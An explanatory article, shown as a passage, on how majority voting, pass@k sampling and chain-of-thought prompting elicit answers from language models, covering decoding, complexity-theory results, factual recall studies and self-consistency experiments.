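# Majority voting and chain-of-thought prompting as ways to elicit knowledge from language models, and their limits

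## What it means to elicit an answer from a language model

Elicitation means getting a language model to produce an answer, or show an ability, that it already has. A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the program predicts the next piece of a text well, and in the process the parameters come to encode both facts and ways of calculating. The model does not use these reliably when asked a question. It can answer the same question wrongly on one try and correctly on the next, or fail when asked for only the answer but succeed when asked to show its working.

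Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting elicit answers without changing the model's parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting, also called step-by-step prompting, has the model write out intermediate reasoning (the chain of thought) before its final answer. Majority voting collects many answers to the same question and returns the most frequent one. How much knowledge these methods can recover, and where they fail, depends on how a model produces text.

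### From tokens to an answer distribution

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule uses these probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the text. This repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end.

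Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so in principle it gives one fixed output. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that outputs still vary in practice, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, note that greedy decoding also discards good texts early, because a token that ranks second now may lead to a better continuation.

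Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A parameter called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has score u_i and the temperature is T, then

```
P(token i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)
```

If a model is choosing between two tokens with scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

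Repeating the whole process on one question yields many texts, each with a final answer. The probabilities of these final answers form the model's answer distribution for that question, and the most probable one is the modal answer. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it. Suppose one text with probability 10% ends in "12", while thirty texts with probability 2% each end in "15". The modal answer is then 15, at 60%, although the most probable single text ends in 12. Greedy decoding generates only one text and can easily give 12, while a vote over many samples estimates the total probability of each answer.

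### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A model's answer distribution depends on its training. A base model has had only pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues a question the way such text tends to continue, which may be with an answer or with more questions. (Some studies use "base" for any model before their own training step.) An instruction-tuned model has had further training on examples of requests and good responses, and often on human judgements of which response is better.

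A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought by default, so a user who tells it to think step by step is asking for something it already does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

When a program can check answers, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its basic form, the model samples several answers to a question, a checker compares each final answer with the known solution, and a parameter update makes the rewarded texts more probable. If every sample is wrong, they all receive the same reward, so comparing them gives the update no direction. Like voting, RLVR therefore starts from answers the model can already produce. Researchers disagree about whether it also adds new abilities, and comparing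 it with voting is one way to approach the question.

### Three ways to score repeated samples

Studies of elicitation report three measures, which are often confused. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample. Maj@n is the accuracy of a majority vote over n samples, though strictly this is a plurality vote, since the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of questions on which at least one of k samples is correct.

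If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1−p)^k. Pass@k for that question is therefore 1−(1−p)^k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses this formula in its model of repeated sampling. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions, so two models with the same average pass@1 can differ in pass@k. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A model with a 50% chance of solving each question has the same pass@1 but a pass@10 of 99.9%.

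In practice nobody knows p. Plugging an estimate of it into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, because (1−p)^k is a convex function of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that has since become standard. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

```
pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
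```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 3 of them correct, and k = 5, it is 21/252, which puts pass@5 at about 92%; the plug-in formula would give 83%.

The estimator is unbiased because it averages over groups of k independent samples, each of which is a fair trial of k attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar proof and also shows that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, because the expected value of any statistic computed from n right-or-wrong outcomes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k has degree k. The samples must also be independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases for one program as n, since test results on a single program are not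 separate attempts.

One example shows how far the metrics can diverge. Suppose that on some question the correct answer has probability 30%, one particular wrong answer has 45%, and the remaining 25% is scattered over many answers that each appear rarely. Breaking ties at random gives:

| Samples | At least one is correct (pass@k) | The vote is correct (maj@n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | about 29% |
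| 100 | over 99.99% | about 4% |

In this example, each sample has a 30% chance of being correct, so the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 1−0.7^10, or about 97%. The correct answer is still a minority answer, because the model gives a particular wrong answer more often. Majority voting does worse as the number of samples grows, since each answer's observed share approaches the model's true probability of giving it. With 1,000 samples, the vote selects the correct answer less than once in ten million times.

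Anyone can run maj@n, because counting answers doesn't require knowing which one is right. To use pass@k as a procedure, someone needs a verifier, meaning a program, model or person that judges whether a given answer is correct. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best sample. In their experiment, Codex-S, an early code-writing model, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. Generating 100 samples per problem and using test programs to select one that passed raised this to 77.5%. Selecting the sample with the highest average token probability instead raised it only to 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on the tests.

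The best temperature also depends on the metric. For one of the smaller models in the same study, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps when a single success is enough. Comparing pass@1 and pass@k at the same temperature can therefore understate one of them.

### Why a model gives a wrong answer

A wrong answer can have three distinct causes. The first is that the model lacks the knowledge, either because the fact or method was not in its training data or because training left no usable trace of it. Sampling then produces guesses, and a majority vote returns the most common one.

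A model may instead hold the knowledge but rarely produce it. If it gives a date correctly in 2% of samples, it will usually appear not to know the date when asked once, but it has about an 87% chance of giving it correctly at least once in 100 samples. Researchers have measured how often models store facts but fail to recall them, and the results bear on how much elicitation can achieve.

The third possibility is that the model has all the knowledge it needs but has not carried out the computation. Someone who knows the multiplication table still cannot name the product of two four-digit numbers at a glance. Language models have a similar limit, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. One pass through the network yields one token and has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot in general carry out a procedure whose length depends on the problem. Writing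 down intermediate results lets later passes build on earlier ones. The limit has moved quickly, though. For OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a competition problem a model can solve half the time without any chain of thought, using the time such problems take people as the measure of difficulty. It found 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that test problems in the training data may have inflated the newer figure.

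The benchmarks in this field differ in which of these causes they bring out. Three of them are mathematical and mostly test computation:

- GSM8K contains about 8,500 school-level word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection from high-school competitions.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

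GPQA Diamond consists of 198 four-option, graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that require both knowledge and reasoning. Natural Questions and SimpleQA test recall. Natural Questions contains real Google search queries with answers from Wikipedia, and SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer.

This sorting is rough. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K may solve the next one by recognizing a familiar pattern, which makes the benchmark less a test of computation and more a test of memory. The answer format matters even more for pass@k. Blind guessing gives a pass@10 of 94% on four-option questions like those in GPQA Diamond, but only about 1% on AIME. A high pass@k is therefore weak evidence that the model knew anything on GPQA Diamond, and fairly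 strong evidence on AIME.

### Why a failed prompt does not prove absence

All three causes produce the same result, a wrong answer, and drawing more samples only partly helps to tell them apart. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1%, a tester who draws 100 samples will see only failures about nine times out of ten, while one who draws 5,000 has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one success. Even then, the result applies to a single prompt, and a model that fails under one wording may still succeed under another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes the same point about prompts that do not suit a given model.

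Good elicitation matters most when developers and governments test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, because poor elicitation will make a dangerous model look harmless. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting a model to break a task into parts and choosing among several candidate responses, as well as heavier ones such as giving the model access to tools. It estimates that elicitation could improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. That estimate covers the full set of techniques, so it gives little indication of how much prompting or voting helps alone. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that on certain agentic tasks the elicitation method affected results much more than the model version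 did.

Testers therefore treat a measured ability as a lower bound. OpenAI tried several prompts and supporting programs on GPT-6 Astra and still described its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more ability. A month earlier, OpenAI had described its tests of an updated GPT-5.6 at maximum reasoning effort as a way to get an "upper bound". That term is too strong if taken literally, because a different prompt or more attempts could still improve the results.

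*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish the conditions of elicitation with each result, because outsiders with better methods can exceed the developer's figure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 conference participants, states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

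Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions, that score partly reflects luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of them, and reporting results on the rest. It also asks evaluators to choose between pass@k and a majority vote according to what they want to measure. Pass@k is the relevant number for an attacker who can run code to see whether it breaks into a system, because the attacker needs only one of k attempts to work. But it overstates what the model offers someone who needs one answer and cannot check it, so the accuracy of a single sample or of a vote is a better guide in that case.

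## Step-by-step prompting and how it changes the answer

Step-by-step prompting changes what a model writes before it commits to an answer. Most language models of 2022 would answer a word problem at once, in a token or two. A step-by-step prompt makes a worked solution the more probable continuation, and the model then produces its answer with that solution already in the text. If x is the prompt, c a chain of thought and a a final answer, then

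```
P(a | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(a | x, c)
```

where the sum runs over every chain the model might write. The prompt moves probability towards chains that contain useful work, and that moves the answer distribution.

### Worked examples and a bare instruction

Step-by-step prompting first became popular in a form that uses worked examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this form on five families of models in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the new question follows several example questions, each with only its answer. Wei and colleagues rewrote the example answers so that each one worked through the solution first. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The plain version gives only the answer, 11. The rewritten version first works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5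 and 6.

The new question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the plain example, the model answered 27. After the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, eight worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. That slightly beat the previous record of 55%, which had required fine-tuning GPT-3 and training a separate verifier. An instruction-tuned, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models got worse. Google's 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6% because it wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense. Questions that need a single operation left little room for improvement, and PaLM stayed at 94.1% while GPT-3 slipped from 90.9% to 88.8%.

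The results also depended on who wrote the examples. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% with plain examples. Two members of the team could not write a prompt that got models to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. The team would have concluded that the models lacked this ability if it had stopped after two attempts.

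Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the examples were optional. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. A second prompt repeated the question and the model's reasoning and ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that the model would finish with something they could score. They ran most of their tests on the same GPT-3 model, with these results on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several operations each:

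| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy far more than giving the model eight examples without steps. Examples with the steps written out raised it even more, but they take effort to write, and Kojima and colleagues found that they help much less when they illustrate a different kind of question from the one being asked.

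Some of the measured gains did not come from reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated inferences, the step-by-step instruction appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. When the researchers changed the phrase that asks for the final answer, accuracy was 54.3% without the instruction and 52.3% with it. The first baseline was low mostly because the model responded badly to the original phrase. On GSM8K, the instruction still raised accuracy with the new phrase, from 12.5% to 40.5%.

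### Why writing steps adds computation

For the largest LaMDA model, chain-of-thought prompting improved scores on GSM8K only when the steps contained the work and came before the answer. Wei and colleagues found that the model scored 6.5% with examples that gave only the answer and 14.3% with examples that included the reasoning. To test whether the reasoning helped simply by giving the model more tokens to compute with, they replaced it in the examples with a row of dots, and the model scored 6.4%. To test whether it helped by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer, and the model scored 6.1%.

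The design of the network explains why order matters so much. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for the current token and all earlier ones, so a transformer can do an enormous number of operations in parallel. But a model with 100 layers computes the next token in only about 100 successive rounds, however long the prompt is. What the top layer works out about one token can re-enter the bottom layer only if the model writes it down as a new token, which every layer can then build on. Writing T tokens therefore allows roughly T times as many successive rounds.

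As a simple case, suppose someone rearranges five cups 1,000 times and describes each move to a model. If the model writes out the order of the cups after every move, it only has to apply one move at a time to a known order, whereas giving the final order immediately requires it to combine all 1,000 moves inside its layers.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this precise. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, using a reasonable number of AND, OR and NOT gates together with gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing t tokens before it answers a question of length n. Their central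 result is

```
TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)
```

On the left are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. On the right are those it can solve with about t + log n cells of memory. The problems a transformer can solve by writing t tokens lie in between. This has different consequences depending on how fast t grows with the length of the question:

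| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most the problems solvable in logarithmic memory, a slightly larger class |
| In proportion to n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and some harder problems |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The proof of the left-hand inclusion builds a transformer that imitates the machine, one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it just wrote and the direction it moves along its tape. The transformer uses its own output as the machine's memory. To find the symbol at the current position, it adds up the recorded moves to get that position, then looks for the latest token that records a write there.

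*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. Without intermediate tokens, these networks can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that is smaller than TC⁰ because its circuits have no majority gates. With T intermediate tokens, they can evaluate any circuit of T gates, in effect by writing down one gate's value at a time.

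Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. Three of them (shuffling five objects, repeated squaring modulo a prime and evaluating a circuit) seem to require sequential computation, while adding numbers modulo 7 doesn't. On the shuffling task, networks that gave only the answer mostly scored about 20%, which is chance level for five options. Networks that wrote out intermediate results did well, even with few layers. Because the intermediate results also gave these networks more information during training, Li and colleagues added a control group that was trained to predict the same results but could not read them back. On the three sequential tasks, the control group did much worse than the networks that could read their intermediate results, especially when the networks were shallow.

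The limits on immediate answers apply to the models people use, however they were trained, though for many problems, including the shuffling task, the limits depend on an unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. The positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable parameters exist for a slightly idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this doesn't mean training will find them. Li and colleagues did train their networks successfully, but on chains that the researchers had designed by hand for each task, whereas a language model has to produce a suitable chain itself.

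The theorems also describe what happens as questions grow without limit, so they imply little about a particular network and a particular question. In the cup example, a network could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and finish 1,000 moves in about ten rounds. A network with 100 layers has enough layers to do this in one pass. The theorems are therefore consistent with GPT-6 Astra solving many competition problems without writing any steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for repeated squaring or circuit evaluation.

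*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that transformers with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with a polynomial number of meaningless filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Filler lets the network do more work in parallel, as *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also explains, but it doesn't add sequential steps, because a token fixed in advance can't carry a result back to the bottom layer.

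Early experiments found no benefit from filler. Wei and colleagues' dots did not improve LaMDA's answers, and according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Newer models behave differently, according to evidence from questions that seem to need no steps.

### Why writing steps helps a model recall facts

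Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) show in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models answer even questions with no parts to work through, such as "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" They tested three models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Since the parameters are the same in both settings, any difference comes from how well the model retrieves what it has stored. The models had no access to search. They answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates with the names of people, places and other entities.

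The researchers drew up to 100 samples per question and computed pass@k. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Reasoning also produced answers that 100 direct attempts had missed, which suggests it did more than make likely answers likelier. If that were its only effect, the scores with and without reasoning would tend to converge at large k, because the model without reasoning would eventually sample the same answers.

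Lucky guesses also raise pass@100, so a model that reasons may just be guessing more widely. A question about a year has perhaps a few dozen plausible answers, and 100 samples could include the right one by chance. The EntityQuestions results are more convincing because Gekhman and colleagues chose four types of question with many possible answers. Accuracy on a single sample also rose.

The gain from step-by-step prompting doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into parts. The questions that SimpleQA-Verified labels as requiring reasoning or several steps benefited no more than the simple ones. But they make up only about a tenth of the set, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

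Gekhman and colleagues tested two other explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first was that extra computation helps regardless of content. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single sample rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The second was that the model performs better just from being in reasoning mode, which they tested by using the sentence only once. That helped less, so length is the likely cause. On a question about Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. It gave the correct year, 2018, with its own reasoning, which contained nothing useful, and with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

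On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler matched real reasoning across the range of k, but it seems to have come close for single samples. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary reasoning scores 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable, extra computation alone accounts for most of the improvement in pass@1, and the content of the reasoning matters more for answers that the model rarely produces.

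That content is largely related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. To test whether such facts help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the model's reasoning, deleted statements that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the same model with reasoning switched off. The model did much better with this list than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it named the tenth king correctly when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given the meaningless text. With reasoning left on and the list in place of the usual reasoning, the model matched its full performance on EntityQuestions with far less computation.

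The researchers call this effect factual priming, by analogy with how one concept brings related ones to mind in people. Their filter removed statements that linked the answer to the question but deliberately allowed the answer to appear in passing, so some of the lists may have narrowed the choice more directly than the term suggests.

A model can also invent the facts it lists. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact in 100 of its own reasoning texts per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this gap could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Comparing texts within each question showed a much smaller gap. On a fitted line, the success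 rate with false facts was roughly 85% of the rate with only correct facts. Even this doesn't prove that false facts cause the errors, since nobody inserted them on purpose. A false fact may just be a sign that the model remembers little about the subject.

The association is useful either way. Keeping only samples whose reasoning stated facts and got them all right raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues propose this filtering for models in use, and suggest that training could also reward reasoning whose facts are correct. However, they checked the facts with web search, which could also be used to look up the answer directly.

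### Which tasks benefit

By 2024, researchers were using step-by-step prompting for almost everything. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, examined whether this was justified. In the papers from three conferences that year, they found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Step-by-step prompting raised average accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or following an algorithm, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

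"To CoT or not to CoT?" also reports new tests on 20 datasets and 14 models, with results that match its review of earlier papers. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by up to 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, two sets of math problems, but made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

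Sprague and colleagues separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, the calculation itself. Writing out steps helped mostly with execution, which fits the account of sequential computation. This limits the method's value, because a model does better when it passes its equations to a solver program than when it solves them in text.

Sprague and colleagues found no gain on knowledge questions, whereas *Thinking to Recall* did, but the two studies measured different things. Sprague and colleagues tested models from before the spread of reasoning models, used greedy decoding and relied heavily on multiple choice, where the model only has to recognise the correct answer in the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues asked models trained to reason to produce obscure facts unaided. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but the training seems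 especially important because filler did not help older models. Separate evidence is needed to show how much a bare instruction helps on factual questions and how it compares with training.

Steps can also lower accuracy. Kojima and colleagues' instruction reduced GPT-3's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%, and Wei and colleagues' worked examples reduced it from 79.5% to 73.5%. Some of the chains were sensible but ended by naming more than one option. Recent reasoning models show similar losses on certain tasks:

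- *Spelling and characters.* *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on strings of characters. Qwen3.6-27B did better with its thinking mode off, notably at recognising palindromes, while Gemma4-31B scored practically the same either way on several tasks that it had nearly mastered.
- *Trick questions.* In *BrainBench* (2026), longer thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant in a social situation, but hurt on some questions about physics and on questions that turn on the scope of a phrase. There the first answer was sometimes right and the model reasoned its way to a wrong one.
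- *Other people's beliefs.* *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) found that long deliberation went along with failure on questions about what a character knows or believes. Models often started from the answer options and looked for a justification for one of them.

These losses may not have a common cause. Part of the explanation may be that a model already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from reasoning but can lose up to 90. *SyntaxBench* suggests that on such tasks the reasoning text adds variation that does more harm than good. But DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored above 99% on two of the benchmark's tasks, so step-by-step reasoning doesn't rule out high accuracy on this kind of problem.

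Errors can also build up along a chain. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct and the model never corrects a mistake, a ten-step chain has no errors 82% of the time and a fifty-step chain only 36%. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's failed solutions to GSM8K problems and found that 46% were almost right, with a single error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. Reasoning models revise their steps, which should make long chains more reliable, but they can also replace a correct result with a wrong one.

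*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. This pattern is hard to interpret because models write more on difficult questions, which they would fail more often anyway. Experiments that set the length directly are better evidence. Capping the number of thinking tokens reduced failures on questions about beliefs, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy declined beyond 2,048 tokens even though the filler contained nothing that could be wrong.

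### Models that already reason

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, tested how much telling reasoning and non-reasoning models to think step by step still improves their answers. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer to respond. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable, so the instruction also caused some errors on questions they would otherwise have got right.

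Worked examples have aged worse than the instruction. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared prompts on GSM8K using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mathstral had special training in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without it. The last column gives each model's best result with examples from the benchmark's own training set:

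| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The instruction added 14 points for Llama and about 2 for the others. Llama sometimes states an answer first and explains it afterwards. On one problem about mixing drinks, it first gave the wrong answer, 16 litres, then reached the correct figure of 15 in its explanation, but kept going until it had confirmed 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got 15. Earlier results with LaMDA also showed that reasoning comes too late to change the answer when the model gives the answer first.

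Worked examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues argue that the examples make a model imitate someone else's style and format, which distracts it from a method it already has. Their next experiment supports this. When they used Mathstral's own correct solutions as the examples, its accuracy was as high as 85.5%, though no better than with the instruction alone.

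Some of the apparent harm from worked examples comes from how answers are scored. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a simple rule looked for the answer in the benchmark's format, and 86.9% when the model was prompted again to state its final answer. It had solved most of the problems but written the answers in a different format.

All three models are small and date from 2024, and GSM8K is now an easy benchmark, so the exact figures won't carry over to current systems. The warning about baselines probably still applies, because developers often report a new model's score with worked examples in the prompt. If those examples lower the score, any method compared with it will look better than it is.

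### The written steps and the actual computation

A chain of thought may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Filler improves recall even though it contains no reasoning, so at least some of the useful computation happens inside the network without appearing in the text. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models include their true reasoning only part of the time. Gekhman and colleagues point to studies in which models left out steps the answer required, or wrote steps that didn't match what the network was doing.

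A correct answer can also follow from faulty steps. Wei and colleagues checked 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found one or two that were right by luck. In one, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming and another third go to eat. The model worked out that each group has 12 penguins and gave 12 as the number left, without subtracting the two groups from 36. Such coincidences are rare when the answer can be any number, but Wei and colleagues warn that they are much more common when there are only a few options.

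## Self-consistency: a vote over sampled chains of thought

One mistake in a chain of thought can make the final answer wrong, and greedy decoding produces only one chain. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling many chains and returning the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. It requires no further training, labelled answers or second model.

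### The procedure

For one question and a chosen number of samples n:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step, with worked examples or a bare instruction.
2. Sample n chains of thought independently, at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain and put all the answers into one standard form.
4. Count how many chains end in each answer.
5. Return the answer with the highest count, using a fixed rule for ties.

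If a_i is the final answer of chain i, the method returns

```
argmax_a Σ_{i=1..n} 1[a_i = a]
```

where 1[a_i = a] equals 1 if chain i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. Dividing an answer's count by n gives an estimate of P(a | x), so chains that reach the same answer by different routes reinforce one another, whereas greedy decoding follows a single route.

One question that Wang and colleagues use as an example concerns Henry, who makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip. The first stop comes after 20 miles and the second comes 15 miles before the end. How far apart are they? With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains gave the correct answer, 25. The first two rows below follow those samples, and the other three are hypothetical:

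| Chain | Reasoning | Answer as written | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 | 25 miles | 25 |
| 2 | Second stop at 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 = 25 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 35 miles | 35 |
| 5 | 60 − 15 = 45 | 45 | 45 |

The vote returns 25, which gets two of the five votes. Most of the chains are wrong, but they make different mistakes, so no wrong answer gets more than one vote. If the program compared the raw text instead of first putting the answers into a standard form, it would treat "25 miles" and "25.0" as different answers and find a five-way tie.

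### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested UL2, LaMDA and PaLM, which were base models, and two versions of GPT-3. They used the same worked examples as Wei and colleagues, drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and averaged the results over ten runs. The comparison was greedy decoding with the same prompt. These are the results on the word problems of GSM8K and the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA:

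| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

Voting helped every model on both tests, and it helped more on GSM8K. One plausible reason is that wrong chains can give many different numbers on a word problem, whereas all wrong chains give the same answer on a yes-or-no question. On a task that requires the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% with both greedy decoding and voting, since a vote cannot return an answer that never appears in the samples.

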